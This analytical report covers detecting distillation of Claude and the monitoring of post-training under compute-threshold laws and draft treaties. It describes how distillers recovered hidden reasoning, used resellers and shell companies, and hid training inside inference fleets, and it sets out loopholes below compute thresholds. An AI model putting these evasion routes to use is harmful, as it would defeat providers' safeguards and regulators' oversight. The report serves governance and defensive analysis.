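A single request used for distillation usually looks innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which many honest customers might write. Variations of that prompt become a sign of distillation when they arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

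Accounts can also show signs of distillation. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the security agencies' list includes round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately, and sudden changes in customers' identifying information.

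Anthropic's figures show that the number of requests per account can vary widely. On Alibaba's busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests, an average of up to 860 each. That is about one request every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate that a company's software could easily reach but a person would not. Moonshot, by contrast, passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account sent fewer than six requests a day on average, about as many as an ordinary user. Volume per account would not have revealed that operation, so a provider has to find what connects the accounts. The resellers who supply the accounts make this harder by mixing distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

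Anthropic also runs a classifier on the requests themselves, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If one request in a thousand came from a distiller and the classifier caught all of them, about half of the requests it flagged would be innocent at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The reported figures do not include the share of distillation requests that the classifier misses.

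### Defences and their results

Distillers value a model's reasoning more than its final answers, because the reasoning shows a student model how to reach those answers. Claude therefore gives customers only a summary of its reasoning and keeps the full text encrypted. Some developers found ways to recover the full text. One tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the developer used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

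Anthropic has since restricted how customers can edit a conversation around the hidden reasoning. It requires some suspicious users to prove their identity, and it has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the figure comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold. The figure also cannot include extraction that Anthropic failed to notice.

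A little outside evidence supports the claim. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that an unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai's next flagship model is late partly because safeguards against distillation have improved. But stronger safeguards on one model can push distillers to another. Anthropic saw Z.ai give up on copying the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, and switch to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which Z.ai's staff judged to have weaker safeguards.

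Defenses against distillation also affect honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier parts of a conversation has legitimate uses, and Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software. The security agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, or move them to a weaker model without notice. A customer flagged by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing why.

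A provider could also mark its answers. Before each token, a secret key would split the vocabulary into two halves, and the model would slightly favour one of them. Readers would notice nothing. A student trained on enough of these answers might pick up some of the preference, and the provider could then test the student's own writing:

z = (favoured tokens − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of tokens tested, and z measures how far the count is from chance, in standard deviations. If the student picked tokens from the favoured half 51 per cent of the time, z would reach 4 after 40,000 tokens, or about eight long reasoning answers. Chance alone would produce a z that high about once in 30,000 tests, if the tokens were independent.

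The 51 per cent is an assumption. How much of the mark survived would depend on how much other text the student trained on. A model trained on public web pages that quote the teacher might also carry a faint mark, even if nobody had deliberately distilled the teacher. Unlike logs, marking could expose a student even if its developer had bought the answers from somebody else. The defences in Anthropic's September report do not include marking.

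### How large a reasoning data set is

The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 average about 5,400 tokens. At Alibaba's peak rate, a developer could collect that many answers in under seven hours, and the thousand examples used to train s1 in half a minute.

The shares of traffic are calculated for a provider that handles a trillion tokens a day, a round number chosen for illustration. At ten times that traffic, every share would be a tenth as large. The table uses 5,400 tokens per answer for the s1 pool.

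| Data set | Answers | Tokens | Share of traffic if collected in one day | Share if spread over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | up to 13 million | 0.001% | 0.00004% |
| Full pool collected for s1 | 59,029 | 320 million | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| DeepSeek's distillation set | 800,000 | 4.3 billion | 0.4% | 0.01% |

None of these campaigns would show up in a provider's total traffic. Assuming the same length per answer, Alibaba's campaign would have averaged about 0.9 per cent of it. The three-month total would be about 0.8 trillion tokens. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's statement that it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from such networks, which is compatible with this estimate.

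In the published cases, providers caught campaigns far larger than a useful data set requires. The smallest, reported by Google, involved 100,000 queries, a hundred times the 1,000 examples selected for s1. Anthropic's research found that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaigns are larger partly because not every exchange becomes a training example. Most of the roughly 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June were used to clean reasoning that Z.ai had already extracted.

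A provider has a better chance of detecting a developer that uses the teacher model to grade answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude in this way. R1-Zero's 650 training cycles produced 5.3 million answers in 198 hours. If an outside model had graded all of them, its provider would have received about 650,000 requests a day, arriving in bursts about 18 minutes apart.

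### Distillation that a provider cannot see

Anyone can download an open-weight teacher and run it privately, in which case no provider receives the requests. The successor to s1 learned from DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public. The security agencies list OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. The American developer Thinking Machines Lab used other models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

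Developers can also get a closed model's answers without querying it themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. Anthropic's logs would have shown real users asking real questions. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reselling service to collect its customers' exchanges, and used a shell company to hide the connection. Some services also run under agreements that the provider will not record conversations, which leaves nothing to search afterwards.

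Providers also have a commercial interest in these accusations, because the companies they accuse sell rival models at lower prices or give the weights away. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Anthropic loses revenue by blocking the traffic, so it is less likely to have invented the campaigns, but this is little evidence of how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven, and that most distillation is fairly benign because developers mainly use the stronger model to process and refine data they already have.

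Provider logs are least useful when the teacher and the student have the same owner. Anthropic notes that the leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. If a treaty barred such a developer from passing a dangerous ability to a small model, only the company breaking the rule would have a record of the teacher's answers.

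## How rules count post-training compute

Whether a post-training run is legal depends on which operations the rule counts, and the rules written so far differ on this. Even a complete record of the run is therefore not enough to settle the question.

### What the laws count

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model, from the start of the large pretraining run, as work on the same model. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can therefore push a model over the threshold long after pretraining, so developers must keep a running total of its compute.

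A different test applies to a company that post-trains somebody else's model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats that company as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case all the duties for systemic-risk models apply.

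| Rule | Threshold | Post-training | What a monitor would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | counts, as does generating private training data | all operations on the model since pretraining began, and those that produced its private data |
| EU guidelines, modified models | a third of the original training compute | only the modification counts | the modification and the original training |
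| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | counts | the running total for the model and its base |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100 million; $5 million for models distilled from one above that line | names only distillation | operations, cost and the identity of the teacher |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | 10^26 operations; 10^20 a second for clusters | unclear | training operations, and each cluster's peak speed |

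California's definition explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The state's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a monitor would need to know a company's revenue as well as its compute to tell whether they apply.

New York's RAISE Act may not keep its distillation clause, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The clause would cover few runs anyway if its $5 million threshold counts only the cost of the distillation itself. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours, and fine-tuning the largest of DeepSeek's distilled models took about 5,000 at most.

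*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the American order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, but only for models already above 10^26.

The EU's one-third threshold is far too high to catch most post-training. For a base model like DeepSeek-V3, the threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 operations, eleven times the amount at which MIRI's draft would ban post-training. Repeating R1's reinforcement learning on that model would use far less. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would probably exceed the one-third threshold, if the 85 per cent of compute that Cursor reports for its own training refers to operations.

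A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company that didn't know the compute behind a model like DeepSeek-V3 would therefore face a cutoff 33 times lower than one that did.

### One model, six totals

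Suppose a company pretrains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. The company then post-trains the model in two stages:

- **Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers.** A private model with 500 billion weights writes 200 billion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^23 operations. The company keeps the best tenth and fine-tunes on it, for another 1.2 × 10^22.
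- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes 1.5 trillion tokens of rollouts, for 3 × 10^23 operations, and trains on all of them, for 9 × 10^23.

The teacher's own training took 5 × 10^25 operations.

| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | 9.0 × 10^24 | no |
| All training runs on the model | 9.9 × 10^24 | no |
| The same, plus writing the rollouts | 1.02 × 10^25 | yes |
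| The same, plus writing the teacher's answers | 1.04 × 10^25 | yes |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 6.0 × 10^25 | yes |
| Peak capacity of the chips, without the teacher's training | 4.3 × 10^25 | yes |

The Commission would expect the fourth total, since its guidelines also count the teacher's discarded answers. If the company had used answers that anyone could download, those answers would not count, and the total would fall to the third figure.

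Erben and colleagues would also arrive at the third figure, but for a different reason. They count a computation if it changes the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Rollouts count because they come from the model as it learns, but collected answers do not, since a developer could train any other model on them. In on-policy distillation, the computation a teacher uses to score the student's own text would count, so two ways of copying the same teacher would give different totals.

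Neither approach counts the teacher's training. If either did, a developer that bought answers from a large commercial model would exceed the threshold after a few hours of fine-tuning a small one. But leaving it out means the total doesn't reflect how much ability the student gained from the teacher.

The last row assumes 30 per cent utilisation in training and 5 per cent when generating text, as in the earlier reinforcement learning estimates. The Commission multiplies peak capacity by average utilisation, so it counts operations performed. Using peak capacity instead can change the result of the one-third test. If a second company had done the post-training, it would have performed 16 per cent as many operations as the pretraining took, about half the one-third threshold. Measured by peak capacity, the share would be 43 per cent, which is above the threshold.

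The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, a margin larger than all of this model's post-training compute. The developer could report 8 × 10^24 operations, which is less than pretraining alone took, and stay within that margin. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks. All the post-training in this example would qualify.

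### Four ways to gain ability below a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission published its guidelines and treat the American order as current law, but the techniques they describe would affect any limit on training compute.

**Fine-tuning** could let a developer improve a model that sits just under a threshold without the extra compute counting. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos look for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model in general. Earlier experiments with Chinchilla suggest that the loss has to fall by 2 per cent before the improvement stands out from chance. Under the scaling law from those experiments, the compute this takes is:

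0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) = 1.144 times the original

They round the extra 14.4 per cent up to 15 and propose to count fine-tuning once it exceeds that share, whether in one run or several. The post-training in the example would count at 16 per cent, but not at the 13 per cent it would come to without the teacher's answers.

This repair measures general improvement in predicting text, but post-training mostly improves particular skills. The s1 fine-tuning run nearly doubled its model's score on competition mathematics with far less than 15 per cent of the pretraining compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge such exceptions, citing a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining compute.

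**Reuse of existing models** includes distillation and two techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model learns from demonstrations by trained models and can outperform them. Reincarnation uses earlier models to train a new one quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these techniques can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of ten. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model that falls below it.

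They suggest that a regulator could either apply the rules to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 operations in the EU. The tenfold reduction more than covers the saving in one comparison they plot, where the best distilled models used 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. Both options also require a monitor to know that a teacher was involved, which sensors on the student's chips cannot detect.

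**Model expansion** adds untrained weights to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it has already been trained, which saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for such models to 5 × 10^24 operations, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. The Commission has since partly addressed this by counting the compute used to train any weights that a developer starts from, but it does not adjust the threshold to account for the saving.

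**Heavy inference** replaces training compute with compute at the time of use, for example by letting the model make many attempts at a problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. Beyond that the gains usually stop, except in mathematics and programming. They propose converting the extra inference into training compute and adding it to the total.

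In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per request, and its developer raises this to 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four. They treat it as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training, which puts the model at 10^26. A model with 50 billion weights uses roughly 10^11 operations to write a single token, so 10^15 is enough for 10,000 tokens, the length of a typical long reasoning answer. Applied literally, this fix would put almost every reasoning model of that size above the EU threshold.

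### Checking what developers declare

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, Erben and colleagues examined how the EU's regulator could check the figures developers send it.

Erben and colleagues' simplest check compares two estimates of a run's compute, one based on chips and hours and the other on weights and tokens. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. The threshold has to be high because honest estimates also differ, by a factor of 1.4 on average in a set of 23. The check could not detect a developer leaving all the post-training out of the example, which would understate the total by 14 per cent. Electricity use would give a third estimate, but that would also come from the developer, and they acknowledge that comparing a developer's own numbers cannot expose fraud.

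Cloud hosts have independent records of how many chips a customer rented and for how long. These records give only an upper limit on a run's size, and a developer may own its host or split the work among several hosts. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or developers to volunteer their hosts' records.

Erben and colleagues suggest finding undeclared runs by checking the identities of large cloud customers and mapping large clusters. The US executive order set the threshold for reporting a cluster at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, so a map using that threshold would leave out even the cluster that pretrained Llama 3.1 405B.

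Their most relevant idea for post-training is that a regulator could investigate models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declare, since benchmark scores tend to rise with pretraining compute. But successful post-training also raises scores. At the rate assumed earlier, seven chip-hours of fine-tuning improved the s1 model's score on graduate-level science questions by as much as using about 11 times the pretraining compute would have. This check might therefore lead a regulator to suspect a hidden pretraining run where there was none, so an unusually high score would only be a reason to ask questions.

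Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also say that compute thresholds would become useless as an early warning if developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them with post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. The small-budget experiments published that year are at least a partial sign of it, although none produced a frontier model.

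### The missing rules on inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison omits California's SB 53, whose threshold also covers only training and later modification. The EU counts inference that produces private training data, but not inference that serves customers.

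Ansari argues for going further because much of a model's ability now appears after training. Developers let models reason for longer, build agents by connecting modest models to tools and memory, and compress capable models to run on consumer hardware, where no cloud host can monitor them. A rule that stops counting compute when training ends misses all of this.

The paper rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference and finds that 15 already use commercially available technology. They are not necessarily ready for enforcement, because none is adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and fine-tuning can remove the controls built into a model. The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

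Counting inference at all raises serious objections. Erben and colleagues leave it out of thresholds aimed at developers because a model's users decide how much inference to run. Pistillo and Villalobos note that heavy inference makes every request more expensive, so it is less appealing as a way around the rules. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

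With a reliable meter on each chip, monitors could enforce a limit on all operations, training and inference combined, without having to tell the two apart. But such a limit, like an expiring licence, could not restrict small post-training runs without also stopping ordinary business. An eight-chip server answering customers at 5 per cent utilisation would exceed MIRI's declaration threshold in about ten months.

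## Separating forbidden post-training from permitted fine-tuning

A training alarm shows that a chip is changing a model's weights. Companies, universities and hobbyists do this legally every day, so an inspector who receives an alarm still has to find out whether the rules forbid that run.

### A day of 10,000 jobs

A hypothetical group of monitored data centres runs 10,000 jobs in a day, of which 8,990 are inference, 1,000 are permitted fine-tuning and 10 are forbidden post-training. The monitor uses the classifier from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which catches 98.9 per cent of training runs and mistakes 3.06 per cent of other work for training.

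| Kind of job | Jobs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 8,990 | 275 |
| Permitted fine-tuning | 1,000 | 989 |
| Forbidden post-training | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,274 |

The classifier catches nearly all the forbidden runs, but they make up only 0.8 per cent of its alarms. Better sensors can remove the 275 false alarms caused by inference, but not the 989 alarms caused by permitted fine-tuning, because those runs really are training. Even a perfect training detector would raise 1,010 alarms, and only 1 per cent of them would be for forbidden runs.

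In Rahman and Tajdari's recordings, 62 per cent of the runs were training, and 97 per cent of the alarms were real training. In the imaginary day, most of the jobs are inference, so the share of alarms that are real training falls to 78 per cent. Their classifier gives each job a probability that it is training, and its user can choose how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. They expect a regulator to set a low threshold and a cloud host to set a higher one, to avoid flagging honest customers, but neither threshold separates one kind of training from another.

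The best-known proposal for cloud hosts avoids this problem by looking only at very large jobs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that hosts could classify their customers' work using data they mostly collect already. They divide AI work into design, training, enhancement (which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and deployment, and would ignore the vast majority of jobs as too small. Ignoring small jobs makes sense when the target is a pretraining run of 10^26 operations, which they calculate would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. They rate classification as "likely feasible" for large-scale pretraining and inference, but give no rating for enhancement. Even for large runs, they warn that an error rate of 5 per cent may be too high, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

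### Permitted fine-tuning in 2026

The best public trace of fine-tuning is on Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the site grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) counted about 2.56 million model repositories in a later snapshot. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that lists 151,448 models derived from the Qwen family, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026.

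These figures only roughly indicate the number of training runs. They include compressed copies, which need no training, and most trial runs are probably never uploaded to the site. The count also depends on the method. The same report implies about 32,000 Llama repositories, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos cited more than 80,000 modified versions. Still, if users publish about 200 derivatives of one model family a day, 1,000 fine-tuning jobs is a modest assumption for a large group of data centres.

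*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models made up 21 per cent of the site's downloads and models with further pretraining another 16 per cent. MIRI's cap on post-training would apply to both groups.

Typical fine-tuning jobs are small. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned models to recognise unsafe prompts, using one chip per run. In total, it took 109 hours on rented gaming cards and cost $88.60. In *PLoRA* (2025), LoRA fine-tuning of models with 3 and 7 billion weights fitted on a single A100, while a model with 14 billion weights needed two chips and one with 32 billion needed four.

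*SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on a cluster one organisation used to develop language models, jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3 per cent of the total but took 73.3 per cent of the chip time. An inspector there could cover most of the computing by examining only those jobs, about one in 30. Jobs that users cancelled took 73.5 per cent of the chip time, so a cancelled run is not suspicious in itself, and a register that listed only completed runs would miss most of the chip time.

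The sectors that fine-tuning serves are harder to establish. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* found that only 2.24 per cent of the models on Hugging Face were linked to one of the site's public applications. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites one study in which 14 per cent of 159,000 models disclosed their training data, and another in which 96 per cent of 1.82 million models had a missing or incorrect entry in a critical field. So a regulator could not work out from these records how much fine-tuning is for medicine, law or programming.

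MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let the treaty body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. The body could allow such runs to exceed 10^24 operations under supervision, or presume approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Most medical fine-tuning is far too small to need an exception. For runs that do need one, inspectors would have to confirm the purpose, and power readings don't show that.

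### Facts that would separate the cases

Five facts could help an inspector decide whether a training run is forbidden. The table shows where each could come from.

| Fact | Sensor | Record | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | upper limit, from chips and hours | count, if the chips have a meter | can check the count |
| Base model | no | yes, from a hash of the starting weights | yes |
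| All post-training of that model so far | no | yes, if every job enters one register | only jobs at the inspected site |
| Training data or reward | no | a hash can show later changes, not the content | yes |
| Resulting abilities | no | no | yes, by testing the model |

Billing records give cloud hosts a good measure of a run's size because they show the chips and hours a customer used. Heim and colleagues judge these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. They also conclude that a host cannot currently check the training data or the details of a model without seeing the customer's code or data.

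The rule determines which of these facts an inspector needs. Under MIRI's draft, size, base model and accumulated operations are generally enough. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove intent. A run's purpose matters only for the exceptions.

Enforcing a rule against teaching a model a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, would require the training data and test results. The size of the training run would be a poor guide, as the gains from the tiny s1 run suggest. Ansari finds growing agreement among researchers that compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but are not enough to regulate AI on their own.

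### A screening sequence

Heim and colleagues outline a procedure for large runs. A host lists the chip configurations that could train a frontier model, checks the identity of customers who want them, asks what they plan to do, and compares their answers with an automatic classifier. If the classifier is unsure, the host investigates. An adaptation for post-training under MIRI's limits could have five steps:

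1. **Cluster size.** Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, with no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, need no monitoring. Larger ones go to the next step.
2. **Workload class.** Sensors on the chips or the power supply sort the work into training and inference. Operators also declare what each job does.
3. **Cumulative account.** A register adds up the post-training operations for each base model. Totals below 10^22 are cleared, those between 10^22 and 10^23 need prior approval, and those above 10^23 need an exception.
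4. **Inspection.** Inspectors read the code, data and reward for jobs that need approval or do not match their declarations.
5. **Test of the model.** Evaluators compare the model's abilities before and after the run.

The cheapest and least intrusive checks come first. In the imaginary day, suppose the cumulative register clears 99 per cent of the permitted jobs that raised alarms and wrongly clears one in ten forbidden runs. Inspectors would have about 22 jobs to examine, 9 of them forbidden. These percentages are assumptions, because nobody has built such a register, but they show why the register matters more than a better sensor.

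The final test also has weaknesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that evaluators must be sure they are testing the right model. Protected hardware could confirm this by comparing the weights under test with those from training. The report also describes the science of evaluation as in its early stages, so a poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

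### A hospital's LoRA job

Suppose a hospital uses LoRA to fine-tune an open model with 32 billion weights on 50 million tokens of clinical notes. At four operations per weight per token, the job takes 6.4 × 10^18 operations. Four A100s at 30 per cent utilisation could finish it in under five hours.

Four A100s are about 1.3 H100-equivalents. If the hospital owns them, screening ends at the first step. If it rents them in a large data centre, the classifier will probably flag the job as training, but the job will pass the account check because it uses less than a thousandth of the amount that requires approval. Even if the hospital tried 120 settings, as many as in the *PLoRA* experiment, the total would be 7.7 × 10^20 operations. None of these checks would require an inspector to read patients' notes.

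The sequence would also clear a job of the same size that used dangerous data. Lowering the thresholds to catch that job would also subject the hospital and thousands of similar users to inspection.

### A reinforcement learning run on 512 chips

Suppose a company applies reinforcement learning to a strong open model on 512 H100s. This is 32 times the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, so the company would already be required to have declared the site. Failing to do so would be a violation regardless of what the chips are doing. Sensors would probably detect the weight updates, although nobody has tested them on a run of this kind.

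The cumulative account is less certain, because it depends on how efficiently the chips work:

| Utilisation | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 20 per cent | 27 hours | 11 days |
| 100 per cent (upper limit) | 5.5 hours | 2.3 days |

After two weeks, the run might have used a third of its allowance or exceeded it. As with R1, only a meter or a token count from the company's records could show which.

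A company that follows the rules would have applied for approval before starting. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would check that the training code used only methods on an approved list. They would also read the training data, here the questions and the program that grades the answers. Power readings might not distinguish a grader that rewards correct proofs from one that rewards working cyberattacks, but tests on copies of the model saved during the run could.

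### Training hidden in an inference fleet

In the hardest case, a developer owns 100,000 H100s that serve customers and secretly uses 1,000 of them for training. At 35 per cent utilisation, the 1,000 chips perform 10^23 operations in 3.3 days. Because the site is registered, its size would not arouse suspicion.

If the classifier judged every chip once, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the 99,000 chips that are not training, three times the number that are. Disguising the run would reduce the number of correct alarms, and the developer could make up for the resulting loss of speed by using a few more chips. The cumulative account would not reveal the run either, because inspectors cannot track chip time to within 1 per cent.

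Random checks offer a better chance of detection. If inspectors could compare the weights in a chip's memory with the declared model, checking 230 randomly chosen chips during the run would give them a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that was training. If only 100 chips were training, they would have to check 2,300 for the same chance, but they could spread the checks over the 33 days the run would take.

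Such checks need inspectors on site or hardware that both sides trust. Permanent on-site inspection has precedents. For example, Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

A developer that owns its data centres has no independent host to report it. For this case, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. If the developer later served the new model to customers under the old name, re-running a sample of logged answers could expose the change. If it kept the model for its own staff, inspectors would depend on spot checks or an informant.

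### The privacy objection

Cloud customers keep trade secrets, medical records and unpublished research on rented chips, and many would object to a monitor that reports on their work. Heim and colleagues rule out giving hosts general access to customers' code and data, and warn that even some technical readings could reveal details of the data. They also point out that governments can compel hosts to hand over information. China requires companies by law to assist its intelligence services, and in 2022 the United States used its foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts.

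One reply is that a monitor does not need the content, and Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry readings reveal none of it. This is a good defence of readings taken once a second, but not of every sensor. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp's much faster probe measures the same kind of field, so a treaty would need rules on who may keep the recordings.

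Heim and colleagues also argue that few customers would be affected, since few can afford frontier training, and that hosts could report only when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Both arguments are weaker for post-training. On the imaginary day, a training alarm would wrongly flag 1,264 jobs, and any company that fine-tunes a model might own one of them. The arguments hold again if grounds for suspicion must include the cumulative account as well as the alarm.

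MIRI's draft would also protect the data from jobs that do reach inspection. Inspectors would leave the data in the building and read it only under supervision, and the site would log their access. Protected hardware might one day let a customer prove a fact about a run, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

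These safeguards limit what inspectors can do with the information, but a company would still have to trust the inspectors. Chinese inspectors must also approve each monitored run, so an American developer would have to show its training code to representatives of its main foreign competitor's government.

### Two pauses in August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the same month that they had paused some of their post-training. OpenAI had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Because the companies made these decisions themselves, the pauses are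 a useful test of whether an outsider could have confirmed a halt to post-training.

Satellite images and power meters would not have been enough to verify OpenAI's two-week pause. A developer that stops one kind of training can use the chips for other jobs, so the site draws about as much power as before. If other research continued during the pause, a classifier on every chip would still have detected plenty of training.

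A cloud host such as Microsoft, which works closely with OpenAI, might have noticed that a group of machines had stopped receiving new weights every few minutes. That would have been evidence that a reinforcement learning run had stopped, but the host would not have known whether it was the run OpenAI meant.

Confirming a pause requires an account of nearly all the chips, because it means proving that no forbidden post-training took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such proofs as a planned function of FlexHEG, the proposed secure processor. At a site with 200,000 H100s running at 35 per cent utilisation, 10^23 operations would be about 0.1 per cent of two weeks' computing. A meter that tracked each model's weights would have made confirming the pause much easier by showing whether anyone had updated the models it named.

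Even that meter could not have confirmed Anthropic's pause, because training in a safer environment uses the same cycle of generating outputs, grading them and updating the weights. To confirm that the higher-risk environments were out of use, someone would have had to read the training configuration and decide which environments counted as higher-risk.

By then the EU's AI Office had the power to demand information from both companies, but it would have received the companies' own records. Interviews might have worked better, because many employees at a large developer would know whether it had paused, and any of them could report a false announcement.
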